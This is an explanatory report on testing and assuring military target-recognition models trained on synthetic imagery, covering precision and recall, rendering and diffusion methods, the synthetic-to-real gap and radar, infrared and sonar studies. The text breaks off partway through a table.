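# Assuring perception models trained on synthetic imagery for military targeting

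## Perception models, synthetic imagery and assurance

A perception model is a trained computer program that finds, classifies or identifies objects in images from a sensor. Armed forces use such models to pick out possible targets, which engineers have long called automatic target recognition (ATR). Training a model usually takes many images with every object labelled, and for an adversary's equipment those images are often few or missing. Developers make up the shortage with synthetic imagery, which a computer renders from 3D models or a generative AI model produces from patterns it has learned. The same shortage makes these models harder to test, because a convincing test needs real images of the targets under the conditions of use.

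In the 2026 air campaign against Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System (MSS), targeting software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. These are counts of strikes, and image detections are only one of many inputs to MSS, which drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024.

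MSS also contains a large language model, which during the Iran campaign was Anthropic's Claude. It works mainly on text, answering analysts' questions, drafting possible courses of action and looking for patterns across thousands of detections made by other models. An image classifier labels images from their pixels. The two fail in different ways, and testing one provides no evidence about the other.

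### From image to alarm

Engineers usually split the model's job into detection (locating an object and putting a box around it), classification (a tank rather than a truck) and identification (a T-90 rather than a Leopard). Usage varies, and a single modern network often does all three in one pass. In MSS, according to CSIS, computer-vision models label potential targets in satellite images or drone video, and each one appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen. People review the labels, and a user can then select a target, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Stanley explained in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them, with target detections, in minutes.

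Human review protects against false detections much better than missed targets. An analyst can reject a box that wrongly marks a school bus as a target. If the model misses a missile launcher, the analyst has no box to review and may never see the launcher, because the system is meant to spare people from looking at every frame.

The images come from several kinds of sensor. Optical cameras record reflected visible light and need daylight and clear air. Infrared cameras work in several wavelength bands, and the longer ones register the heat that objects give off, so a tank with a warm engine looks very different from the same tank parked overnight. The military refers to the two together as EO/IR (electro-optical and infrared). Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into a picture. It works at night and through cloud,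 but a vehicle appears as a scatter of bright points that shifts with the viewing angle. ("Synthetic" refers to the antenna; the images are real.) Sonar makes images from sound echoes under water, at much lower resolution, and the echo from the same object changes with water depth, temperature and seabed.

The model gives each candidate object a score, typically between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked that it means that. The developer or user sets a threshold, and only candidates that score above it become alarms. Lowering the threshold finds more real targets but also raises more false alarms.

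Two ratios describe the result. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of true targets that the model finds. Suppose a set of test images contains 100 launchers, and a tester runs one model at two thresholds (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 90 of 150 = 60% | 90 of 100 = 90% |
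| 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 50 of 52 = 96% | 50 of 100 = 50% |

Real detectors can have results close to those in the bottom row. Berndt's *Teaching AI to Spot Vehicles When Real Data Is Scarce* describes a vehicle detector that the defence-software company Systematic trained on 420 real and 420 rendered images and tested on 320 real ones. It reached 97% precision with 48% recall. For every 100 vehicles, it missed 52 and raised one or two false alarms, so the precision figure alone would make it look much better than it was.

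The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which lies closer to the lower of the two. Berndt's detector scores about 65%. US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) asked bidders for precision, recall and F1 all above 85% in *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* (2025), a call from SOFWERX, an innovation hub that works with the command. The F1 requirement is redundant, because the harmonic mean of two numbers above 85% is also above 85%. The call opens with the complaint that computer vision "rarely performs as intended". Research papers more often report mean average precision (mAP). To compute it, a tester sweeps the threshold from high to low, averages precision over all levels of recall, and then averages over the object classes. mAP is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold,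 and a fielded system has to run at one.

Precision also depends on how common the targets are. Take a model that finds 90% of launchers and raises a false alarm on one empty image tile in a thousand. In a test where half the tiles contain a launcher, its precision is 99.9%. If the same model searches a region where one tile in 10,000 contains a launcher, it raises about 11 false alarms for each launcher it finds, and its precision drops to about 8%.

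The harm an error causes depends on how the model is used. A false alarm that gets past review can lead to a strike on civilians. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. Reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, not an image model, but a wrong label on a building or vehicle could have the same result. A miss can leave a launcher free to fire, or let an attack drone reach the vehicle the model was supposed to protect. A misclassification is both errors at once, since a truck labelled as a tank is a false tank and a missed truck. Choosing a threshold therefore means choosing between harms, and engineers have no special authority to make that choice.

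### Three ways to make a picture

Rendered imagery starts from a 3D model of the vehicle. *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, by Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues, describes a pipeline that the Dutch research organisation TNO built in Blender, a 3D graphics program. A script places the model in front of one of 100 panoramic backgrounds, turns it to a random angle, picks a paint texture and sets a virtual camera 10 to 100 metres away. Blender then computes how light would travel from the scene to the camera. Because the script sets the vehicle's position, the image can be labelled automatically with its exact location. Game engines such as Unreal Engine render images faster, usually with simpler physics. Simulating infrared images requires modelling surface temperatures, and simulating SAR images requires modelling radio scattering. For sonar, the TNO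 team simulated the echoes from a metal cylinder and inserted them into real recordings of the seabed.

Generative models can produce synthetic images without a 3D model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt. A general-purpose diffusion model can draw a plausible armoured vehicle but cannot reliably draw a specific type, such as the Fennek, a Dutch and German scout car. To address this, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, gave the diffusion model FLUX a small set of extra weights for each of 15 vehicle types, trained on only 8 or 24 real photographs per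 type. They then generated 150 new images of each type. A separate detector drew the bounding boxes, and each image's class label came from the set of weights used to generate it. The label is therefore correct only if the model drew the intended vehicle.

Hybrid methods try to combine the geometry of a rendering with the look of a photograph. The same TNO team extracted the outlines of its Blender vehicles and made the diffusion model follow them, which fixed the pose and viewpoint and let the team reuse the rendering's bounding boxes. Pasios (2026), in *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap*, restyled whole frames from game engines. A diffusion model first made materials and lighting more realistic, and a second network then shifted the frames towards the look of a particular set of real street photographs. Any restyling risks adding, removing or distorting an object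 while the old label stays in place. Pasios ran a ready-made detector on the frames before and after restyling and got similar scores (48% mAP against 49% and 48%), which makes widespread errors of this kind unlikely, although an average over a few hundred frames could hide rare ones.

### Why armed forces use synthetic images

The simplest reason to train on synthetic imagery is that some targets cannot be photographed. An adversary will not let foreign cameras record a new missile boat in fog, at dusk and from every side. Heslinga and colleagues add that even a large collection of pictures may no longer represent what a model will meet after an equipment upgrade, new paint or a change in doctrine. Footage that does exist may also be too sensitive to share with the people who train the models.

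Real data also takes a lot of work to collect and label. For one British trial at Portland Harbour, around 200 scientists, service personnel, company staff and foreign partners spent five days recording visual, infrared and radar data from ships, ground vehicles and aircraft, according to the government's announcement, *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air*. After such a trial, someone still has to draw a box around every object in every frame.

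SOCOM's programme for autonomous drones and boats illustrates these reasons. In June 2026 its officials asked for a tool that command staff could run themselves to produce labelled EO/IR video, mainly of maritime scenes, and planned to choose one vendor in October, according to DefenseScoop's *SOCOM seeks ‘self-service’ synthetic data generation platform to boost drones’ computer vision* (2026). SOFWERX's call, *Synthetic Data Generation for Computer Vision (CV) Model Development*, is open to physics-based rendering, game engines, generative models and mixtures of them. In a question session with bidders, recorded in SOFWERX's *UxSAI Synthetic Data Modeler AE Q&A Telecon Transcript* (2026), officials acknowledged that they had no real data, or extremely little, for some objects. They set no minimum level of realism but planned to train models on each finalist's output and measure how well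 those models performed, which is a more useful check than a realism score.

The US Army is using synthetic imagery even earlier in a system's life. For the XM30, the planned successor to the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle, it is developing a model to detect and recognise drones using images from Duality AI's virtual sensors, before the physical system exists. This comes from a company announcement carried in Defence Industry Europe's *Duality AI joins U.S. Army’s XM30 programme to advance counter-drone AI technology*, and its claim that such data can match or beat real data deserves caution because it comes from a seller. *Synthetic Environments for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML)*, by Army researchers Rao, de Melo and Krim (2021), was more guarded, finding no systematic method of making synthetic data that gave any assurance of better real-world performance. The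 synthetic-to-real gap, meaning the performance a model loses when it moves from synthetic images to real ones, can be large. TNO's 15-class detector scored an mAP of 0.34 on real photographs after training on renderings alone, and 0.56 once the team added two real photographs per class.

However, real imagery is scarcer for some targets than for others. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that Britain signed an agreement in August 2026 to train models on Ukraine's Avengers Labs database, which contains battlefield recordings of millions of objects, including tanks and artillery. The case for synthetic images is therefore much weaker for equipment now used in the war in Ukraine than for a vessel that no friendly sensor has ever recorded.

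### Words for evidence

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. It always refers to stated operating conditions: the targets, backgrounds, weather, sensors and viewing angles for which the model is approved. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 ties assurance to AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

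Defence engineers have an older set of terms for simulations, namely verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A). For a program that renders tanks as a thermal camera would record them, verification is checking that the code computes what its specification calls for. Validation is comparing its images with those of a real thermal camera and judging whether they are close enough for the purpose. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the program for a stated use, such as training vehicle detectors for temperate daytime scenes, and it does not cover other uses, such as desert nights. People also use "accreditation" for the perception models themselves, as the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency does in its 90-day process for companies' computer-vision models. Certification, the usual term in civil aviation, is an authority's formal finding that a product meets published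 requirements.

Machine-learning researchers use "validation" in a different sense from VV&A, which causes confusion. They divide their images into a training set, from which the model learns; a validation set, on which they compare versions and settings; and a test set, which they keep back for the final measurement. Fokkinga and colleagues had 959 real photographs and used 360 for training, 150 to choose the best version of each detector and 449 for the test. A score on the validation set overstates the model's performance, because the developers picked the version that did best on it. None of these steps is validation in the VV&A sense. The TNO team collected all 959 photographs from the web, so its test measures how well the detectors do on web photographs, not how well they would do on images from a drone's infrared camera.

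SOCOM officials told bidders that synthetic data was meant mainly for training but might also be used for test and evaluation "when appropriate". If one simulator supplies both the training and test images, a single fault in it can corrupt both the model and the test meant to expose the fault. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. For instance, if a renderer gave every hull the wrong temperature, the detector would learn to expect that temperature, and the test would score this as correct.

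## The gap between synthetic and real imagery

The synthetic-to-real gap is the difference between two scores on the same set of real test images, one for a model trained on real images and one for a model trained on synthetic images:

gap = (score after training on real images) − (score after training on synthetic images)

If a detector trained on photographs reaches an mAP of 0.70, and the same detector trained on renderings reaches 0.45 on the same test photographs, the gap is 0.25 (the numbers are invented). Both runs should use the same network and training recipe, or the gap will partly reflect differences in those.

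Many researchers use the term more loosely, for the drop in one model's performance between synthetic and real test images. This drop is easier to measure because it requires no real training images, but it also depends on how hard each test is, and it can be negative. In *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024) trained the RetinaNet detector on simulated vehicles inserted into real radar backgrounds. Its average precision was 88% on simulated vehicles and 91% on real ones. Neither figure shows how well RetinaNet would have done after training on real vehicles.

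Measuring the gap in the strict sense requires real images of the target, some to train the comparison model and others to test both models. Developers have no such images of a vessel that no friendly sensor has recorded, so they can only measure the gap on vehicles they do have real images of and assume that it will be similar for the vessel.

### Appearance and content

Synthetic images can differ from real ones in appearance (noise, texture, contrast and blur) and in content (which objects, poses, equipment and scenes occur). A rendered tank may look exactly as a thermal camera would record it and still be wrong because crews have added armour since the 3D model was built. Better simulation of sensor physics can reduce the appearance gap, but reducing the content gap requires knowledge of the adversary's vehicles, which image processing cannot supply.

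Errors in content and errors in appearance are hard to separate in radar images. The wavelength is often about 3 centimetres, so an open hatch or a misplaced fuel drum changes the pattern of bright points, and a small error in content looks like a large error in appearance.

The article *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes both kinds of error in a widely used set of radar images. The simulated ground is rough but level and empty, while real ground has rocks, plants and changing soil. The 3D vehicle models have no dents or dirt. The simulation also uses fast approximations, because a full solution of the radio physics would take too long to compute.

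### What theory can guarantee

Machine-learning researchers call the training images the source domain and the images a model processes in use the target domain, a term unrelated to military targets. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives an upper limit for a classifier's error in the target domain, which here means real images.

Let H be the set of classifiers that training could produce, for example every possible setting of one network's weights. For a classifier h in H, let S(h) be its error rate on synthetic images and R(h) its error rate on real ones. For two classifiers h and g, let S(h, g) and R(h, g) be the rates at which they disagree with each other on synthetic and on real images. The bound is

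R(h) ≤ S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ½d is the largest difference between S(h, g) and R(h, g) for any pair of classifiers in H. Some texts, including *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), define d as that largest difference and drop the ½. λ is the smallest value of S(h) + R(h) over all classifiers h in H.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. Whenever h mislabels a real image, either h* mislabels it too or the two disagree, so R(h) ≤ R(h*) + R(h, h*). By the definition of d, R(h, h*) ≤ S(h, h*) + ½d. Whenever h and h* disagree on a synthetic image, at least one of them is wrong, so S(h, h*) ≤ S(h) + S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives R(h) ≤ S(h) + ½d + S(h*) + R(h*), and the last two terms sum to λ.

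An invented example shows what d and λ measure. Suppose every rendered T-62 carries a fuel drum and no rendered T-72 does, while in the field the reverse is true. A classifier that uses the drum is always right on renderings and always wrong in the field. If the turrets also differ visibly, a classifier that uses the turret is right on both, so λ is small. The two classifiers always agree on renderings and never agree in the field, so d is as large as it can be. A model could still succeed in the field, but training on renderings gives it no reason to prefer the turret. If the images are too coarse to show the turret, no classifier can be right on both kinds of image, and λ is large. In a passage quoted in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), Ben-David and colleagues concluded that training on the source domain alone is hopeless when λ is large.

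Developers can measure S(h) on fresh synthetic images. They can estimate d from unlabelled real images, typically by training another classifier to tell real images from synthetic ones. The more easily that classifier succeeds, the larger d is. Estimating λ requires correctly labelled real images, because λ includes an error rate on real images. When no real images of the target exist, developers can measure neither d nor λ for that target, so even a perfect score on synthetic images sets no practical bound on R(h). Real images of other vehicles, or of empty terrain, give values only for those vehicles and that terrain. Any claim that the model will work on the unseen target therefore depends on the assumption that λ is small, which developers can support only with engineering knowledge of the target or by analogy with vehicles for which real images exist.

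The bound is also loose. A large network can usually tell renderings from photographs, which makes d large. With 2% error on synthetic images, ½d at 60% and λ at 5%, the bound guarantees only that real error is at most 67%. In practice models often do much better. Heslinga and colleagues plotted the internal features of a TNO vehicle detector trained on renderings and 24 real photographs per class, and the real and rendered images formed clearly separate groups. The detector still reached an mAP of 0.76 on real photographs. The bound is therefore a poor predictor of scores and is mainly useful for making explicit what a developer has to assume.

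One family of methods, domain-adversarial training, tries to reduce the divergence d directly by training a network to produce internal features from which a second network cannot tell real images from synthetic ones. It needs real images of the target, but they need not be labelled. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that this can backfire, because changing the features also changes λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a lower limit on λ for every method of this kind. For example, a network can make rendered tanks look like photographed trucks in its internal features, and the estimated divergence would still fall.

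### The radar evidence

Radar offers the clearest measurements, because researchers have simulated the same vehicles that appear in MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public set of real images that an airborne radar recorded more than twenty years ago. The standard test covers ten classes, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Models train on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, and the test set holds 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. The score is accuracy, the share of images labelled correctly, and guessing would score about 10%. Every image shows one of the ten vehicles, so the test does not measure false alarms on empty ground or how a model handles other kinds of vehicle.

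The usual comparison score for training on real MSTAR images is 95%, which Morgan obtained and which *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) uses as its reference. This score is inflated because the training and test images show the same individual vehicles, in the same configuration and parked in the same spots, so a classifier can improve its score by recognising background features such as bushes.

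SAMPLE pairs real MSTAR-type images with simulated ones in an attempt to isolate the appearance gap by removing the content gap. Using photographs and notes from the radar collection, its makers adjusted each 3D model by hand until hatches, doors and equipment sat where they had been during the collection. A network they trained on real images was almost perfect on real test images, but one trained on their synthetic images did far worse. Inkawhich and colleagues closed most of that performance gap with general-purpose techniques. They added random noise to the training images, switched off random units during training (dropout), and averaged the predictions of several models (bagging). Training only on SAMPLE's synthetic half, they reached almost 95% accuracy on its real half.

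Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux tested how much of this success depended on the matching. SAMPLE's makers had shifted each real image so that the vehicle lined up with its synthetic counterpart. A fielded system could not do that, because it would need to know the vehicle's class already. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux put the unshifted images back and added variants of two vehicles, the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, whose equipment differed from the 3D models. The best recipe then scored 49%, or 66% once they also shifted the training images at random. The recipe that scored 66% had scored 89.5% on the original test, so it lost about 23 points. The new test was still easy, because three-quarters of the synthetic training images matched the measured vehicles and all the views came from a 70-degree arc.

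Next, the team dropped the matching. They downloaded one 3D model per MSTAR class from the internet and simulated radar images of it from all sides. The models had the sorts of errors a developer working from a few photographs would make. The bulldozer's blade was up when the real one was on the ground, the truck was 40 centimetres too long, and the simulation treated a log on the back of an anti-aircraft vehicle as metal. The recipes that had scored up to 91% on SAMPLE in the team's comparison reached at most 27% here, or 54% with random shifts. Training converged normally every time, so the training runs would have given a developer without real test images no sign of the problem.

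The team's own recipe, called ADASCA, raised accuracy to 75%. Later work on the simulators took it further:

| Training images | Real test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real MSTAR images | MSTAR | 95% |
| SAMPLE, synthetic half | SAMPLE, real half, aligned | almost 95% |
| SAMPLE, synthetic half | SAMPLE, unaligned, with added variants | 66% |
| MOCEM simulator, 2022 | MSTAR | 75% |
| MOCEM simulator, 2025 | MSTAR | 81% |
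| Salsa simulator, 2025 | MSTAR | 86% |
| MOCEM and Salsa together, 2025 | MSTAR | 88% |
| Salsa with varied ground surfaces, 2026 | MSTAR | 87% |

The 2025 rows come from *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay et al., 2025), which gave both simulators the same 3D models and surface materials so that only the simulation method differed. MOCEM searches the 3D model for a short list of shapes that dominate radar echoes, such as flat plates and the corners where two or three surfaces meet, and calculates each one's echo from a formula. The search is exact, so it finds even small parts, but it leaves out any echo path that fits none of the listed shapes. Salsa fires a dense grid of virtual rays at the vehicle, follows each through up to five bounces and adds up what returns. It needs no list of shapes, but it can miss small parts when the rays are too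 far apart. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux et al., 2026), accuracy fell to 42% when the rays were spread so thinly that each one stood for a tenth of a square metre.

MOCEM's simulated image of a BMP-2 was closer to a real image in some areas of the vehicle, and Salsa's was closer in others. Training on both sets gave the model a wider range of examples, which was more likely to cover the real images. The gain over Salsa alone was only 1.6 points, perhaps because both simulators use the same 3D models, approximations of radio physics and shortcut for forming the image. Averaging over the two cannot cancel errors they share.

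The 7-point gap between 95 and 88 is less exact than it looks, partly because models trained on real images do much worse when the test vehicle is a different example of the same type. In 2022 Camus and colleagues trained Morgan's network on one T-72 variant and tested it on the others, and accuracy on the T-72 fell from 93% to 72%. For the BMP-2 it fell from 80% to 68%. The model trained on MOCEM images scored higher on both classes, at 77% and 80%, but the two models used different networks and training recipes, and the comparison covers only two classes.

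However, the team chose a ray density in 2026 by comparing the MSTAR scores of several, which makes MSTAR partly a validation set in the machine-learning sense. The team's employer, Scalian DS, also develops both simulators. The best reply to these doubts is a single-blind trial that Camus and colleagues mention in the 2025 paper. The people who simulated the images and trained the models had never seen the test data, which covered different targets and a different radar. The paper reports similar results but gives no figures for the trial.

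The remaining errors vary by vehicle. The model trained on both simulators labelled one T-72 image in five as a T-62, and counting the two tanks as a single class would raise overall accuracy to 92%. The model also mislabelled about 16% of the images of the ZIL-131 truck. These errors may matter more for a strike, because eight of the nine other classes are armoured vehicles.

### Infrared, optical and sonar evidence

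Studies with cameras more often measure what synthetic images add to a set of real ones, which is a different quantity from the gap.

Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, used infrared video of eight vehicle types, recorded by a US Army laboratory and distributed by the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC). They trained a small detector on 9,000 real images of the vehicles' fronts and rears, then tested it on side views. This split imitates a common military problem, in which some real footage exists but not from the angle that matters. The detector scored 90.0% on mAP50, which counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Adding 9,000 synthetic images from the Unity game engine, including side views, to the training set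 raised the score to 94.6%.

The team then looked at which pixels led the detector to confuse vehicles, and edited the 3D models. The detector had mistaken a civilian SUV for a BTR-70 armoured carrier, so they made the SUV's surface less shiny and closer to the real one. The hot engine of a ZSU-23 anti-aircraft vehicle resembled the BTR-70's exhaust, so they made the engine much darker than it really is. Either change alone raised the score to 95.7%, and both together raised it to 96.1%. These scores are averages over four training runs, but the pixel analysis used test images, so some of the last 1.5 points may come from tuning the 3D models to the test set. The training and test images also come from the same recording campaign, so the 90% starting point is probably higher than it would be at a new site.

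*Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* (2024), by Felter, Sustaita and Starling of the US Military Academy, compares four ways of using synthetic images to train a model to detect tanks seen from drones. It was published in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA). The training data were 508 real images, mostly from the war in Ukraine, 1,254 frames made with Unreal Engine and 810 pictures generated with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. Training on synthetic images alone did poorly on the 183 real test images. Training on real images and then on synthetic ones brought no significant gain, apparently because the second stage overwrote some of what the model had learned in the first. Mixing the two from the start gave an mAP of 0.719 with the Unreal frames and 0.700 with the generated pictures, about 10% better than real images alone. Training on synthetic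 images and then on real ones came close, at 0.716 and 0.695. The ranking of the two image sources is uncertain, since the generated pictures did better on the validation images in most of the comparisons. The mixed sets were also about 2.6 times (generated pictures) and 3.5 times (Unreal frames) as large as the real set, so the model took more training steps, and the study cannot separate the effect of the extra steps from that of the images' content.

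TNO's experiments come closer to measuring what a synthetic set lacks. Heslinga and colleagues started from a varied set of renderings of four vehicle classes and reduced one kind of variation at a time, for example by cutting the number of backgrounds from 100 to 4, using a single paint texture, or keeping only four viewing angles. Every reduction lowered the score on real photographs. With 15 classes, a model trained on a set with little variation did much worse than one trained on the full set, and it still did worse after the team added real photographs to both sets.

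The detail of the 3D models also matters. In *Balancing 3D-model fidelity for training a vehicle detector on simulated data*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues found that some of the 15 classes reached 85% accuracy while the detector never identified others correctly. Accuracy tended to be higher for classes whose 3D models had more polygons, with counts ranging from 625 for the M109 howitzer to 12,261 for the T-90 tank. Simplifying the detailed models to about 1,000 polygons made the scores more equal but lowered overall mAP from 35% to between 29% and 32%, depending on the method and the detector. The researchers acknowledge that polygon count may partly be a proxy for other properties, such as texture quality or shape accuracy.

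These results seem to conflict with those of Mital and colleagues, who got better results by making a vehicle's engine less realistic. Both findings can hold if realism matters most in the parts that distinguish one vehicle from another. Smoke-grenade launchers help to identify a T-90, but they became plain blocks when Eker's team simplified the tank's 3D model. The engine's hot spot at the rear is common to many vehicles, and darkening it in training images teaches the perception model to give it less weight.

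The size of the gap also depends on how the sensor data is presented to the model. TNO trained sonar classifiers on its simulated echoes from two dummy munitions. A classifier that received the data as ordinary sonar images did almost as well on real munitions as on simulated ones. A classifier that received the same data as charts of echo strength by frequency and angle did substantially worse on the real ones. The real test set contained only 87 images of the munitions, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

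### Methods that narrow the gap

Domain randomisation and adversarial training need no real images of the target. Domain randomisation varies the simulated conditions far more than real conditions are likely to vary, so that real images fall inside the range. On each pass through the training set, ADASCA gives every image a new radar resolution, a new level of background echo and sensor noise, and a new vehicle position. It also deletes half of the vehicle's brightest points at random. The ranges are deliberately wide for anything a developer cannot know in advance, such as the brightness of the ground.

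Adversarial training changes the pixels of each training image in the direction that most increases the model's error, and then trains the model to give the right label anyway. If x is the image and g is the gradient of the error with respect to its pixels, the altered image is

x′ = x + r · g/‖g‖

where r sets the size of the change, and Camus and colleagues used r = 2. A model trained this way cannot lean on faint pixel patterns, because the attack disrupts exactly those. That helps with synthetic images, whose faint patterns are the least likely to match reality.

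The 2022 study measured the effect of each component on real MSTAR images by removing them one at a time. A standard network with random shifts scored between 26% and 43%, depending on the ground brightness the team had assumed. Domain randomisation raised this to 50% and was useful mainly because it removed the need to guess the brightness correctly. Adversarial training raised the score to 67%, a larger network to 73%, and averaging over several models and several shifted copies of each test image to 75%. Leaving variation in the ground surface out of the simulation lowers the score by some further points.

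Developers who lack pictures of the target often have pictures of the terrain. In the detection study described at the start of this section, Camus and colleagues cut holes in real radar backgrounds and filled them with simulated vehicles and their shadows. RetinaNet scored 91% on real vehicles when predicted boxes had to overlap the true ones by only 25%. At the usual 50%, its score fell to 83%, and that of a second detector, Faster R-CNN, fell from 89% to 49%. The team attributed the drops to the small size of the vehicles in the images, where a few pixels make a large difference to the overlap. Both detectors learned only to find vehicles, which is easier than telling ten types apart.

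Where some real photographs of the target exist, mixing them into the training set is the most reliable method. TNO's 15-class detector, which had already improved greatly with two photographs per class, reached 0.76 with 24. TNO mixed real and rendered images within each training batch, which fits the West Point result that training order matters. The renderings contributed less as the number of photographs grew.

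In GAN refinement, the first of the GAN's two networks learns to alter simulated images by adding features that only real images have. Two groups, one of them led by Camus, reached almost 95% on radar images this way. But Camus and colleagues report that, in their earlier work, a GAN could not refine vehicle classes when its training included no real images of them. This is probably because the corrections depend on the vehicle. The echoes a simulator gets wrong vary between hulls, so real images of a T-72 do not show which ones it gets wrong on an unfamiliar launcher. The second network was also trained on real images of only the known classes, so it may push the launcher towards looking like one of them. The diffusion models that Fokkinga and colleagues trained for individual vehicle types also each needed at least eight real photographs of the vehicle.

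## Artifacts that classifiers learn as cues

Part of the appearance gap comes from artifacts, patterns that a generator or renderer leaves in its images and that real images lack. Many are too faint for a person to notice. They harm a classifier modestly when every class in the training set has them, and much more when only one class does. Developers can easily end up with only one such class because they use synthetic images for the targets they cannot photograph.

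### Where artifacts come from

Most recent text-to-image models are latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of the picture. *Synthetic Leprosy Image Generation Using Mask-Conditioned Latent Diffusion and Transfer Learning* (Abdulkadir, 2026) adapts one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, to make medical images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 contains an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained before the rest of the model. The encoder shrinks a 512 × 512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, stored as a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the grid. The grid therefore has room for outlines, colours and coarse texture but not for all the fine grain.

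In a latent diffusion model, the denoising network works on a compressed grid instead of pixels, and a decoder turns the finished grid into a picture. The same decoder produces every picture and fills in the missing fine detail in a regular way. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, isolated this stage by passing real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The content and layout stayed the same, but fine detail, local texture and edges changed.

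A GAN's generator starts from a small grid of numbers and enlarges it several times, usually doubling the width and height each time. Each doubling produces four values from one, using the same learned filters everywhere in the image. Neighbouring pixels that come from the same value therefore resemble each other in a pattern that repeats every few pixels, like a faint lattice. The decoder of a latent diffusion model also enlarges its grid, eightfold in each direction, so it can leave a similar pattern.

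The traces still differ between types of generator. Li and colleagues put the same photographs through the autoencoder and through SRGAN, a GAN that restores shrunken images. SRGAN left stronger block patterns but more natural edges. They then trained a detector of AI-made images on each set of traces. The detector trained on autoencoder traces did better on diffusion images, and the one trained on SRGAN traces did better on GAN images.

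Real images carry marks that synthetic ones lack, and the absence of these marks can be as strong a cue to a classifier as a lattice. Light reaches a camera as separate photons that arrive at random, so even an evenly lit wall gives slightly uneven pixel values. The camera's electronics add more noise, and small differences in sensitivity between pixels leave a fixed pattern on every frame from that sensor. In most colour cameras, each pixel records only one colour, and software estimates the other two from the surrounding pixels. A renderer produces none of these effects unless the developer models them. A diffusion decoder can produce something that looks like grain, but the grid it works from is too small to hold random noise for each pixel.

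Some artifacts come from how the developer prepares the images. In 313 of the 764 leprosy photographs that Abdulkadir used, software had covered a colour-calibration card with a flat rectangle, and the adapted generator reproduced some of these flat patches. Blanking out the targeting overlay in drone video could likewise leave patches that a generator reproduces.

### Why networks use patterns that people miss

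Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the training images, but a label such as "tank" does not specify which pixels should count. Texture is an easy cue for convolutional networks, a common kind for images, because their early layers respond to patches a few pixels wide, and almost every patch of a textured object contains some of the texture. Recognising a shape requires later layers to combine distant parts. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which such networks tended to rely on texture and on high spatial frequencies, meaning changes in brightness over a few pixels.

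In photographs of natural scenes the high frequencies are weak. The amplitude S falls with frequency f roughly as

S(f) ∝ f^(−α)

where α is a positive constant, so the finest detail contributes little to what a person sees. Diffusion models depart from this curve, often with too much energy at the high end. A viewer would rarely notice, but a network receives exact pixel values, and a shift of two or three brightness levels out of 256 is a usable signal if it recurs across thousands of images.

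### Better-looking pictures, worse training data

Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested whether artifacts matter less as generators improve, using thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. They took 200 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and had each model generate 500 images per class from a prompt containing only the class name. They then trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional classifier, on each set of 100,000 images and tested it on 50 real photographs per class, where guessing would score 0.5%. They also trained object detectors on some of the sets, using boxes that another model drew.

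| Training images | Released | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator | Detection mAP on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% | – | 20.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% | 11.9% |
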